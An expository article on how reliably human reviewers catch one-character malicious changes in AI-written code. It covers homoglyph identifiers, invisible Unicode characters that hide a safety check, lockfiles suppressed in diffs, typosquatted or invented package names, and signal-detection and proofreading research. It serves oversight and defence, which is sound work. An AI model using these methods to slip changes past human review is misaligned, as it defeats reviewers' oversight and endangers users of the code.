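# How reliably human reviewers can catch tiny malicious changes in AI-written code

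## Small changes in code and how reviewers see them

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. Software teams rely on it to find mistakes and keep out deliberately harmful changes. How well it works depends a good deal on the size of what the reviewer has to find. A missing function or a strange network address tends to stand out, but a tiny deviation, a change of one or a few characters that alters what the code does or which outside package it loads, may take up a fraction of one line among thousands.

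AI models that write code make the problem worse. They can produce more code in minutes than a person can read closely in a day. Their code also usually follows the conventions of its language, with sensible names and tidy comments, so it lacks the clumsiness that might make a reader slow down. Many plans for overseeing AI systems end with a person who reads the output and approves it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors are serious, explains why that step is hard to remove. If accountability rests with a person, handing the checking to another AI system only creates a second output that needs checking, and a human reviewer with limited capacity must still do the final check. The paper adds that better models make the remaining errors rarer, and human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so checking very accurate output can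 take more effort than checking mediocre output.

### Characters, code points and glyphs

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard for doing so, gives each character its own number, called a code point. A character is abstract ("Latin capital letter A"), and the mark that represents it on screen or paper is a glyph. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Introduction* to the standard, Unicode does not define what glyphs look like. The font and the software that draws the text determine their appearance.

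*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a paper on errors in digital text collections, traces the letter A from stored bits to the screen. The file holds the bits 01000001, which the encoding maps to the code point U+0041. The code point identifies the character, and the application draws the glyph that the font supplies, which is all the reader sees.

Version 17 of the Unicode standard assigns code points to more than 150,000 characters from the world's scripts. With so many characters, some were bound to look alike, as Davis (2023), the Unicode Consortium's co-founder, points out in *Source Code Handling*, a short public account. Characters that look the same or nearly the same are called homoglyphs, or "confusables" in Unicode's terminology. The standard example is the capital A, which has a separate code point in each of the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets but looks identical in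 most fonts.

The resemblance does not affect a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run, because it works on code points rather than glyphs. This matters most for identifiers, the names a programmer gives to variables, functions and other elements of the code. Two identifiers that differ in one code point normally name two different things, even if they look the same on screen. Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*, observe that many modern languages, including Java, Rust, Swift and Go, accept identifiers with letters outside the basic English set.

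### What the reviewer opens

On most teams, a change arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that waits for review before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Pull requests*, the documentation of the largest code-hosting site, describes a page whose tabs include the discussion, the results of automatic tests, and "Files changed". This last tab shows the diff, the added and removed lines that reviewers read to understand the change. If a project requires approvals, the page flags any that are missing.

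A diff compares stored characters, so if someone swaps a homoglyph into an existing line, the diff shows the old line as removed and an identical-looking line as added. An alert reviewer may find this odd and stop, but a stray space at the end of a line, which is common and harmless, can look the same. When an AI model has just written a new file, the diff marks every line as added, and the reviewer has no old version to compare it with.

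Most programs use dependencies, which are outside code that usually comes as packages from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or the Python Package Index (PyPI). The program specifies a package by name, and the registry delivers whichever package has exactly that name. Packages have dependencies of their own, so one added line can bring in many packages that nobody on the team chose.

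Package managers write a lockfile, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency. According to *package-lock.json*, the manual page for npm's JavaScript lockfile, each entry can hold the version number, the address the package came from and an integrity string, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the package's contents change at all. Everyone who installs the program from the same lockfile therefore gets the same packages. However, the lockfile doesn't protect a team that chose the wrong package to begin with, because every later installation will fetch that same package.

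npm also lists readable diffs of the dependency tree among the purposes of the file. Hosting sites work against that purpose, for the understandable reason that lockfiles are long and dull. Linguist, the program with which GitHub classifies files, counts the common lockfiles as generated files, and a comment in its code notes that generated code "is suppressed in diffs". The check for npm's lockfile is still there in Linguist 9.4.0, a newer release. GitHub hides generated files by default, and a project that wants to see them has to change a setting. On Bitbucket, a rival site, teams can choose which files to leave out: as Atlassian's *Exclude files from pull request diffs* explains, the name of an excluded file stays in the list of changed files while its changed content disappears from the diff, and the example settings begin with lockfiles. A reviewer can thus read every line on the screen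 and never see the record of what the program will download.

### Where the evidence lies

Tiny deviations fall into three classes, depending on whether the evidence is visible on the screen, present only in the stored code points, or outside the code.

**A visible change of an ordinary character.** In C, one equals sign stores a value in a variable, while two compare values. A condition with one sign where two belong overwrites the variable it should have tested, and the program will usually still compile. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a study of tampered compilers, uses this slip to illustrate what it calls maliciously misleading code, which looks correct but does something else. The study treats the slip as manageable because it is well known, so teams can train reviewers to look for it and use tools that highlight or forbid the confusing construct.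 A reviewer who knows C can see the fault on the screen, but might not look at the right spot or might misread one sign as two.

Some ordinary characters are borderline members of this class. The digit 0 and capital O, or the digit 1 and lowercase l, are easy to tell apart in a font made for programmers but hard in others. Davis and colleagues mention that the Rust compiler, which warns about confusable identifiers, makes an exception for such pairs.

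**A homoglyph or an invisible character.** *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), the Unicode Consortium's standard for people who build programming languages and editors, contains a harmless example in C. A short function appears to set every entry of a table of numbers to zero. Its outer loop goes through the rows and its inner loop through the columns, and both seem to use a counter named i. The inner counter is actually a Cyrillic letter that looks like i, but the instruction that writes the zero uses the Latin i of the outer loop, which doesn't change while the inner loop runs. The program therefore writes zero repeatedly to the first position in the first row, the second position in the second row, and so on. In a table of three rows and three columns, it sets only the three diagonal entries to zero and leaves the other six unchanged.

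A careful reviewer might still object to this function's style, because programmers normally give the inner counter a different name. If both letters were the Latin i, the function would work as it appears to. The author could therefore reply that the code works, the reply would look true, and the swapped letter might stay in the code.

Invisible characters can also make code look different from what the compiler reads. The Unicode Consortium describes a line-ending character that an editor displays as a line break but a C compiler ignores. A safety check can then appear on its own line below a comment while the compiler treats it as part of the comment, so the check never runs. Other invisible characters, which exist so that Arabic and Hebrew display properly, can make symbols appear on the screen in a different order than in the file.

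All of this can happen without an attacker. The standard also describes a programmer who switches keyboard layout halfway through a name and leaves one Latin letter at the front of a Russian word. The compiler later rejects what looks like the same name, and "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal it". Davis recalls that the Consortium had worked on lookalike web addresses since 2004, such as PayPal's address with a Cyrillic letter in place of an a. Source code got comparable attention only after November 2021, when a public demonstration showed that code could look safe to human reviewers but contain hidden traps.

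**A lookalike dependency.** A reviewer may read every letter of a package's name correctly and still approve the wrong package. Programmers install a popular Python library for machine learning as "scikit-learn" but import it in their code as "sklearn". If they put "sklearn" in the list of packages to install, they request a different package, which exists to keep malicious actors from taking the name (PyPI, 2022). In October 2022 that package had about a fifth as many downloads as the real one, which suggests the mistake is easy to make. Since December 2023, trying to install it has produced an error message.

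The two names visibly differ by five characters, but Python programmers see the wrong name every day, and nothing on the screen marks it as wrong. Only the registry shows which package belongs to which name, and PyPI describes itself as a place for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them". Registering such a name in the hope that people will install the package by mistake is called typosquatting. In a variant specific to AI models, the model invents a package name, which a stranger can then register.

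### How to score a reviewer

A reviewer can miss a deviation because it looks no different from harmless code, or because it looks slightly odd but the reviewer lets it pass. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, distinguishes between these two failures. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists industrial inspection and medical diagnosis among the theory's uses.

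The theory starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the observer wrongly reports. A hit rate alone is nearly useless, since a reviewer who objects to every line has a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work and likewise warns that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious.

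According to the theory, each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies from item to item, for harmless items as well as for targets, but targets give more on average. The observer reports an item when the evidence passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. The criterion, c, is how far the observer's level lies from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

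d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

A reviewer who reports 85% of the planted defects and wrongly objects to 2% of the harmless lines has a sensitivity of z(85%) − z(2%) ≈ 1.04 + 2.05 ≈ 3.1 and a criterion c of −½(1.04 − 2.05) ≈ 0.5. This reviewer distinguishes defects from harmless lines well, but the positive c means that they lean towards saying nothing. A second reviewer with the same sensitivity and no lean (c = 0) would report about 94% of the defects and object to about 6% of the harmless lines. In a change with 1,000 harmless lines, the second reviewer would raise about 60 needless objections and the first about 20. Colleagues would notice the extra objections, so it is easy to see why reviewers drift towards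 reporting less.

A c of about 0.5 is realistic. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, asked people busy with another task whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an unexpected object said yes, as did about 7% of those shown nothing extra, which gives a c of 0.45.

Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, which has led to remedies that would fail if the cause were a decline in sensitivity. Moving the criterion only trades misses against false alarms. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if targets and harmless items become easier to tell apart.

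The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both kinds of item produce normally distributed evidence with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov doubt that the spreads are equal for some tasks. Small experiments can also produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also uses, adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of targets. A reviewer who finds all four planted errors then gets a hit rate of 90%.

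The formula gives a d′ of exactly zero for a perfect homoglyph, a character that the font draws identically to another. This assumes that nothing else on the screen differs, so there is no warning, coloured mark or old version of the line. The harmless and altered lines then look the same, so whatever rule a reviewer follows, they are equally likely to object to either, and the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. Someone who objects to 2% of lines will catch 2% of the swapped letters, by luck. WISE, an online statistics tutorial, has a parallel example of a man who claims to be deaf. If he truly heard nothing, he would report a sound equally often whether or not there was one.

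Reading the line again more carefully cannot help, because the reviewer sees the same thing each time. Only a change in what the screen shows can raise d′ above zero, such as a font that distinguishes the two glyphs or a tool that flags the unusual code point. A lookalike dependency can also leave d′ at zero if the reviewer does not know the correct package name, but the reviewer can look the package up instead of relying on the diff.

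## What theories of reading predict about missed characters

No reader can tell a perfect homoglyph from the character it replaces, but most other tiny changes are visible, and whether a reviewer notices them depends partly on how people read. Psychologists have detailed theories of reading, but they built and tested them on prose. For code, the theories offer only predictions, some of which contradict each other.

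### Where the eyes go

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps, and the reader takes in text during the stops between them, called fixations. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees at the centre of the visual field, so readers must look directly at most words, as *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* explains. In ordinary reading, a fixation usually lasts 225 to 250 milliseconds and a jump covers seven to nine letters, according to research summarised in *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. Between 10% and 15% of jumps go backwards. Readers get useful letter information from about 18 to 20 characters around each fixation, most of them to the right in English, and use nothing from the lines above or below.

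If this holds for code, a reviewer cannot compare the old and new versions of a line in one look, even when the diff puts one directly above the other. The reviewer has to remember the old line while looking at the new one.

Skilled readers fixate most words. In *The PSR corpus*, a set of eye-movement recordings from Persian readers, about 53% of words received one fixation, 25% received several, and 23% received none on the first pass. Readers also process a word to a fairly high level before they skip it. They often skip a predictable word that they can see coming up on the right, but they are unlikely to skip a different string in its place. Huang and Staub (2021) conclude in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* that half a century of research has shown the popular belief that skilled readers do not look at most letters and guess the rest to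 be mostly wrong. Kenneth Goodman had argued something close to that belief in a 1967 article calling reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game", and had used it to explain why people keep missing the same misprints in their own papers.

Readers can look directly at an error and still miss it. Huang and Staub describe an experiment in which readers noticed a repeated "the" in a sentence 46% of the time, and only 66% of the time when they had fixated both copies. When they missed it, their eyes moved just as they did over a correct sentence. These errors were whole words, so the rates do not carry over to single characters. But they are a reason not to assume that a reviewer who looked at a line has checked it.

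### How E-Z Reader moves from word to word

The best-known computer model of eye movements in reading, E-Z Reader, divides the work on each word into four stages:

1. **Visual stage.** The reader picks up the rough shapes of several words at once, which is enough to aim the next jump.
2. **Familiarity check.** The reader recognises the written form of one word as familiar. This starts the preparation of a jump to the next word.
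3. **Lexical access.** The reader fully identifies the word. Attention then shifts to the next word, often before the eyes do, so the reader gets a preview of it.
4. **Integration.** The reader fits the word into the sentence while already working on the next one. If this fails, the eyes pause or go back.

Preparation for leaving a word therefore begins before the reader has finished identifying it. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, give the model's formula for the average length of the familiarity check. It uses the word's frequency in the language and its predictability, which is the share of people who supply that word when they see only the text before it. With a probability equal to its predictability, the reader guesses the word outright and the check takes no time. Otherwise it takes, in milliseconds,

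t = 124 − 11.1 × log(frequency) − 76 × predictability

If half of all people would guess a word, the check takes 0 milliseconds half the time. The other half of the time, it takes 38 milliseconds less than for an equally frequent word that nobody would guess. Each doubling of a word's frequency also shortens the check by a fixed amount. *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* explains that the check is slower for long words and for words further from the point of fixation. Readers can often complete the check for a short, frequent, predictable word during the preview, and their eyes then skip the word. If the reader has not yet made sense of the preceding word, the model sets predictability to zero, so predictability no longer shortens the check.

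In SWIFT, the main rival model, readers attend to several words at once. An internal timer moves their eyes forward, and difficult words slow the timer (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Eyettention II*). The two models differ in mechanism, but in both, readers pass quickly over easy words.

Word frequency and predictability do not describe what happens when one letter is wrong. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) point out in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* that E-Z Reader does not cover misspellings, or grammar errors other than severe ones. Its familiarity check should react to a non-word error, a typo such as "posibility" that yields no real word, but not to a word error such as "eats" in place of "eat", because "eats" is a familiar word. The model does not explain why readers catch some errors and miss others, or why they do not always notice the same error.

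Huang and Staub fill part of this gap with a theory of rational inference. On this theory, readers infer what the writer meant from how likely the writer was to intend a given message and how easily that message could have turned into what they seem to see. If a reader considers it 1,000 times likelier that the writer meant "count" than "cuont", and the visual evidence favours "cuont" by 50 to 1, the reader should still settle on "count", by 20 to 1. If this happens quickly enough during integration, the eyes never stop and the reader never becomes aware of the error. This silent correction helps people read prose but is a weakness in code review, because the computer runs the code as written.

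### Letter shapes

To match a word to memory, a reader has to identify its letters. Abstract accounts hold that the reader discards font, size and capitalisation early and keeps only the identity of each letter, so that "house" and "HOUSE" lead to the same stored word. Much of the evidence comes from masked priming, in which experimenters flash a string too briefly for people to notice and measure how much it speeds up their response to the next string. *Visual similarity effects on masked priming* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2013) reviews the finding that "kiss" speeds up responses to "KISS" about as much as "edge" speeds up responses to "EDGE", although only "kiss" looks like its capitalised form.

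Their own experiment tested lookalike characters with 37 students. The string 484NDON, where digits replace similar-looking letters, helped people recognise "abandon" more than 676NDON did. But HRHNDON, which uses similar-looking letters instead, helped hardly more than DWDNDON. The researchers had matched the digits and letters for how easily people confused them with the originals, so appearance alone could not explain the difference. They argued that the task required people to tell letters from other letters, but not from digits.

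A follow-up study, *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2015), supports this explanation. Participants judged whether two three-letter strings matched. When the task required them to tell the lookalike letters from the originals, a lookalike prime gave no advantage over a dissimilar one. When it did not, the lookalike prime sped up responses by 30 milliseconds. Lookalike digits, which participants never had to tell from letters, sped up responses in both conditions, by 41 and 47 milliseconds. Readers thus accept a lookalike more readily when they don't expect to have to tell it from the original.

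Instance-based accounts hold that memory keeps traces of each encounter with a word, including its appearance. *Dissociating the Effects of Visual Similarity for Brand Names and Common Words* explains that people see "house" in so many forms that the details average out, but they nearly always see IKEA in the same bold capitals. A word that always looks the same should therefore be harder to recognise in another form. Research on brand names partly supports this prediction. In *A Matter of Font*, Labusch, Perea and colleagues (2026) found that changing either the font or the capitalisation slowed people down, though only font changes reliably raised activity in the brain's word-recognition area. They note that these results also fit mixed accounts, in which readers store both abstract letters and familiar shapes.

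### Letter order

Early models of reading gave each letter a fixed slot. Under that scheme, JUGDE and JUPTE are equally close to JUDGE, since each has three of its five letters in the right place. But readers find JUGDE much more wordlike, and *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?* credits this effect with overturning the fixed-slot scheme.

One family of replacements assumes that readers store a word as ordered pairs of letters, which need not be neighbours. *Relative letter-position coding revisited* uses the example of "rock", which contains the pairs ro, rc, rk, oc, ok and ck. The misspelling "rcok" keeps all of these pairs except oc, whereas "radk" keeps only rk. The other family assumes that readers perceive each letter's position imprecisely, so they can read neighbouring letters in the wrong order.

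Massol and Grainger (2022), in *Effects of horizontal displacement and inter-character spacing on transposed-character effects*, argue that both mechanisms operate. They showed people two strings of six characters in a monospaced font, each for 300 milliseconds, and asked whether the strings were the same. In the first experiment, people missed 45% of the differences when two characters had swapped places and 28% when two had been replaced by others. Swaps were harder to catch than replacements for consonants, digits and symbols such as & and #, but the gap was largest for consonants, which suggests that blur affects all characters and a looser code for order affects only letters. Even so, people made about as many errors overall on symbols as on consonants in the first experiment, and more on symbols in the second (38% against 30%).

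Readers may notice a letter swap even when they can still understand the word. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) gave 40 adults sentences in which every word of five or more letters could contain a swap. Comprehension stayed high, averaging 94%, but reading slowed. Swaps at the start of a word ("rpoblem") did the most harm, followed by swaps at the end and then in the middle. When asked afterwards to circle any swapped words that had been impossible to understand, 31 of the 40 circled none. They were not asked which words were misspelled, so this result does not show how many swaps they had noticed.

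### Predictions for code

In code, the same identifier may occur twenty times on a page. If this repetition makes a name frequent and predictable in E-Z Reader's sense, reviewers should spend less time on each later occurrence and miss a change in the twentieth more often than in the first. Rational inference predicts the same, because after nineteen correct copies the author very likely meant that name again.

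Abstract and instance-based accounts of letter shape disagree about names such as userId and userID, which are different identifiers in many languages. On a strict abstract account, the two names contain the same letters, so a reviewer should easily mistake one for the other. On an instance-based account, a programmer who has seen userId thousands of times in the same font should notice that userID looks odd, as should a letter from another alphabet with a slightly different glyph. This familiarity would help little with a new file written by an AI model, because the reviewer has no memory of names the model has just made up.

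Software already catches many non-word errors. If a typo produces a name that the program never defines, most compilers reject it, and Python reports an error when it runs the line. Reviewers are left mostly with word errors, such as "row" where "column" belongs, which pass the familiarity check and can be caught only through integration. A reviewer should therefore catch more by working out what the line ought to do than by reading it slowly. Huang and Staub's evidence on speed is consistent with this. Slower adults noticed somewhat more swapped words, but seven- and eight-year-olds, who read very slowly, reported a repeated "the" only 18% of the time, about as often as they reported errors in correct sentences.

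Punctuation marks in code are short, frequent and often predictable, the same properties that make readers skip words. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* reports that readers of Spanish skip articles even when the gender or number is wrong. By analogy, a reviewer may not look directly at an equals sign or a minus sign, seeing it only while looking at the name next to it. In C, swapping the two symbols in `x += 1`, which adds one to x, gives `x =+ 1`, which sets x to one. Massol and Grainger's results suggest that readers lack the extra tolerance for swapped symbols like these that they have for swapped letters, but that the swaps are still hard to see.

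Many tokens in code, such as abbreviations and package names, are not words. Theories of reading predict that reviewers will look longer at an unfamiliar token because it is so rare. But they have no remembered spelling to compare it with, so a wrong letter should be hard to notice. In names reviewers know, changes near the beginning should be easier to notice than changes in the middle.

The work of Kinoshita and colleagues implies that a reviewer who expects only English letters will accept a near-identical foreign letter as English. Warning reviewers about possible lookalikes should therefore help, as long as the two glyphs differ at all.

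### Where the predictions could fail

Programmers do not read code in the way these models assume. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, note that programmers' eyes scan many areas of code, often across several files, and return frequently to earlier places as they work out what the program does. In E-Z Reader, a reader skips a word after recognising it, whereas a programmer may never look at a line at all. This would make misses more common than the models imply, although frequent returns give the programmer several chances to catch a change in other lines. Parts of the theory may still apply to code, since research reviewed in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) found that expert programmers look at tokens more briefly than novices and skip more of them.

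The prediction about repeated identifiers is also uncertain, because word frequency in the models represents years of experience with a language, and seeing an identifier twenty times in one afternoon may not have the same effect. Identifiers also often join several words without spaces, and studies of prose are of limited help in predicting how people read them. *Reading without spaces* reports that two earlier experiments on swapped letters in unspaced text produced contradictory results.

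The largest difference may be the reader's purpose. Warrington and colleagues told participants to concentrate on understanding the sentences, whereas a code reviewer is supposed to look for faults and knows that one character can change the result. Rational inference implies that the reader's purpose should matter. In one experiment that Huang and Staub describe, readers corrected implausible sentences less often when many of the other sentences were also implausible. But a reviewer who has just approved fifty clean changes has little reason to expect a fault in the next one, and may go back to reading for what the author meant.

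## Experiments on proofreading prose

Proofreaders, like code reviewers, read to find errors, and psychologists have measured how many they catch. Readers who know that a text contains misspellings usually find between 75% and 90% of them. They find fewer when an error produces another real word or when nobody has asked them to look for errors. Both conditions are common in code review, where software has already caught many of the misspellings that are not real words and reviewers seldom have a particular reason to expect a one-character error.

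### A single swap of two letters

Swapping two letters in a word can produce a non-word, as when "track" becomes "trcak", or another real word, as when "trail" becomes "trial". Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tested how people proofread for each kind of error in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*. In the first experiment, 48 people aged 18 to 25 looked for swaps that made non-words. In the second, another 48 looked for swaps that made real words, in otherwise identical sentences.

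Each person first read 90 sentences for comprehension and then proofread 90 others, 30 of which contained one error. The sentences appeared one at a time, each on a single line in a monospaced font like those programmers use. After each one, people said whether it had contained a spelling error. If they were wrong, the word "INCORRECT!" appeared for three seconds.

People found 89% of the non-word errors and 81% of the real-word errors. They wrongly reported an error in about 2% of the correct sentences in the first experiment and 3% to 4% in the second. Average sensitivity (d′) was 3.05 for non-word errors and 2.53 for real-word errors. The group rates imply a criterion c between 0.4 and 0.5 in both experiments, so people leaned towards not reporting an error, even with instant feedback.

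People looking for wrong words found fewer errors than people looking for non-words, even though they took more time. They slowed from 304 words per minute in ordinary reading to 226, while those looking for non-words slowed from 327 to 299. In both experiments, people looked directly at 89% of the altered words when they first reached them. At first, they spent longer on non-words (375 milliseconds) than on wrong words (330), compared with 240 for correct words in ordinary reading. But they later went back to 46% of the wrong words and 28% of the non-words, and in total spent an average of 710 milliseconds on each wrong word and 513 on each non-word.

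Schotter and colleagues suggest that careful readers take a second look because they wait to see whether the next word makes an apparent error correct. A sentence in which runners train "on the trial", for example, can still turn out to be correct if the next word is "course". In code, a wrong variable may likewise look right until the reviewer reaches the line that uses the result. If that line is in another file or outside the diff, the reviewer may never have a reason to go back.

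Reading times on the correct sentences showed that proofreaders changed what they checked to suit the kind of error they expected, rather than simply reading everything more cautiously. People looking for non-words spent no longer than usual on common words when they first read them, but about 30 milliseconds longer on rare ones. Predictability affected them no more than it did in ordinary reading. People looking for word errors slowed down on common words too. They also checked how well each word fitted its sentence, spending 75 milliseconds longer in total on unpredictable words than on predictable ones, compared with 21 milliseconds in ordinary reading.

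A reviewer who expects only typos may therefore check that every name is spelt correctly without checking that it belongs there. How many errors such a reviewer would miss is unknown, because neither group had to find the other group's errors. A narrower search may leave even more of the text unread. In an earlier experiment that Schotter and colleagues review, word frequency had almost no effect on people searching a text for one particular word, probably because they could match its appearance without identifying the other words. Someone who scans a diff for the name of a known dangerous function may read the rest of the code just as superficially.

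### Misspellings in a longer text

A question after every sentence leaves little room for attention to wander. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, instead gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore, double-spaced and adapted from Wikipedia. It contained 40 misspellings, each with one vowel replaced so that the word would still sound the same ("sistem" for "system"). It also contained ten repeated words and ten gaps where a word was missing. Three groups read the text with different instructions and marked these shares of the errors:

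| Instruction | Misspellings | Repeated words | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Find as many errors as possible | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Understand the text, and circle any errors you notice | 71% | 31% | 34% |

Having to understand the text as well did not noticeably lower the number of misspellings people found, but not being asked to proofread lowered every score. The third group's 71% is also inflated, because Harris and Perfetti left out the 14 of the group's 63 participants who had circled nothing. If those 14 counted as having found nothing, the rate would be about 55%. Some of them had probably seen errors and not bothered to mark them, but a fault that a reviewer notices and doesn't report still enters the program.

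Even people who knew to look missed about half of the repeated and missing words. Huang and Staub describe a similar rate for a repeated "the". The words in such a sentence are all spelt correctly, so checking them one by one does not help. A close counterpart in code is a missing negation operator, which in many programming languages is a single exclamation mark.

In the first group, individual readers marked between 51% and 100% of the misspellings. People with larger vocabularies tended to find more (a correlation of 0.42), but scores on a spelling test did not reliably predict how many a reader would find.

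Harris and Perfetti also tested whether readers overlook errors in words they expect, as theories of reading predict. They placed the same misspelled word after a word that made it predictable ("solar systim") or after one that did not ("cosmos systim"). The first group found about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% in unpredictable ones. The gap came mostly from misspellings in unstressed syllables, of which the group found only 77% when the word was predictable. The other two groups also missed more errors in predictable words, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

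People also seem to miss more errors in common words. In research that Schotter and colleagues review, people overlooked "grean", a misspelling of a common word, more often than "sleat", a misspelling of the rarer "sleet". These results make it more plausible that reviewers will miss a changed letter in a name they have just read many times. But if the effect in code is about as large as the six points in the biography, most misses will have other causes.

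### Errors that only the meaning gives away

Errors are easiest to find when people can detect them by looking at one word. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) compared such errors with ones that depend on the surrounding text. In theGPT-free setting of the study, 48 adults read passages of about 350 words, each with eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning. The errors of meaning included wrong words, such as "moon" for "sun", and swapped pairs, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". Readers had seven minutes per passage, which is ample for a page of prose.

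The readers found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. Half of them were aged 64 to 79. The older readers did as well as the younger half on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, so a team of working age might score above the averages on grammar and meaning.

The 39% is far below the 81% for real-word swaps in the experiment by Schotter and colleagues, although both concern correctly spelt words in the wrong place. Several differences could explain the gap. Schotter's readers knew exactly which kind of error to expect, judged each sentence separately and learned at once when they were wrong. They also only had to say whether a sentence contained an error, not find or correct it. Shafto's readers had to look for three kinds of error across a whole passage, and some of the altered sentences still read smoothly. For example,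 a passage that swaps "many" and "few" is still grammatical, so a reader can notice the error only by following the argument.

Code review resembles Shafto's task more closely. Reviewers look for many kinds of fault at once, and a line with the wrong variable or a reversed comparison can still be valid code. They may also wait months for feedback on what they missed.

Shafto also measured how much of the difficulty lies in finding the errors. In half of the passages, bold italics marked every error, so readers only had to correct it. Marking raised the share of errors corrected from 59% to 83% overall, and by 37 percentage points for errors of meaning. Readers overlooked 39% of the unmarked errors, but gave wrong corrections for only 7% of the marked ones.

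This suggests that software could usefully point reviewers to suspicious places and leave them to judge whether anything is wrong, since finding where to look is the part of the task that people do worst. The benefit would be smaller in practice than in the experiment, where every mark pointed to a real error. Reviewers have a reason to ignore a tool that also marks many harmless lines.

### Reading for letters or for meaning

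Looking for misspellings seems to make meaning harder to follow, which is a concern for reviewers if errors of meaning are the hardest to find. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) tracked the eyes of 60 Swedish speakers reading 146-word pages. Each person read two pages normally, two thoroughly, two by skimming and two to check the spelling, and answered five questions about each page.

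Checking spelling and reading thoroughly took about the same amount of time, and both took longer than normal reading. Thorough reading raised comprehension by about a third of a point out of five, while checking spelling lowered it by about 0.7 points, roughly as much as skimming did. A reviewer who spends a long time checking characters may therefore understand a change no better than one who skims it.

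People read more methodically when checking spelling, judging by their eye movements. They made shorter jumps and longer fixations, and looked back more often. Normal readers spent less time on words further down the page, while people checking spelling spread their time much more evenly. This is an advantage for finding a fault near the end of a text, but the study cannot show how large it is, because the pages contained no spelling errors. The researchers left errors out so that everyone would read identical texts.

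Looking for errors doesn't always reduce comprehension this much. The students whom Harris and Perfetti told to concentrate on errors still answered 88% of the questions about the biography correctly, compared with 95% in the group that read for both purposes, but the questions were deliberately simple. Reviewers who have to check both spelling and logic by hand could make a separate pass for each, though none of these experiments tested this. It would be better still to have software check the spelling, so that reviewers can concentrate on what the code is for.

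### Familiar text

Reviewers often know the code around a change, but it is unclear whether this helps them. Harris and Perfetti describe contradictory findings from earlier research. In two studies, people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had already read it. Researchers in another study found that familiarity made people less likely to find the errors. They suspected that the results differed because the earlier participants had proofread whole essays, whereas theirs had seen only sentences taken from the essays.

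How people become familiar with a text may also matter. In further experiments, people who had typed out a passage were more likely to notice misspellings in it afterwards, but those who had used its information to write their own essay were not.

Familiarity with a text could make errors easier or harder to find. Shafto notes that finding errors of meaning takes attention, and cites evidence that familiarity with a text makes them easier to find. A reader who knows what a text is about presumably has more attention to spare. But a familiar text is more predictable, and readers tend to miss misspellings in predictable words. A reviewer who knows a program well might therefore be quicker to notice that a calculation uses the wrong quantity, but slower to notice that a common name is missing a letter. This is a guess, but it would reconcile some of the findings.

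The person reviewing AI-written code is often the person who asked for it. They know what the code should do but have not typed it, so they lack the kind of familiarity that helped people notice misspellings. They may also tend to see what they asked for. The experiments on prose do not show which of these matters more.

### Text size, spacing and font

Little research has tested whether changing how a text looks helps proofreaders catch more errors, though such changes take almost no effort. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, found only two experiments on line length in proofreading, one of which was also the only experiment on line spacing. They had to draw much of their evidence from studies of how easily people read and understand text.

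In an experiment on line spacing and line length, 39 Chinese students proofread passages on a screen. Line spacing affected how many errors they found, but line length made no significant difference. The experimenters recommended 1.5 line spacing, which did about as well as double spacing. They suspected that characters on neighbouring lines interfere with each other in single-spaced text.

The other experiment, by Porte, did find an effect of line length. Porte showed four lines of text at a time to 60 Spanish students who were struggling in an English writing class. The students found the most errors with lines of 45 characters and the fewest with lines of 75, the longest in the experiment. Porte concluded that people check better when they have less text in view, and recommended scrolling or covering part of the screen. The Chinese results cast some doubt on this advice, because more scrolling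 was associated with faster but less accurate proofreading.

The evidence on text size is more consistent. Larger characters help up to a point, and size matters more than the choice of font. People's preferences are a poor guide to performance. In one study of web pages, participants preferred justified text but performed better with left-aligned text.

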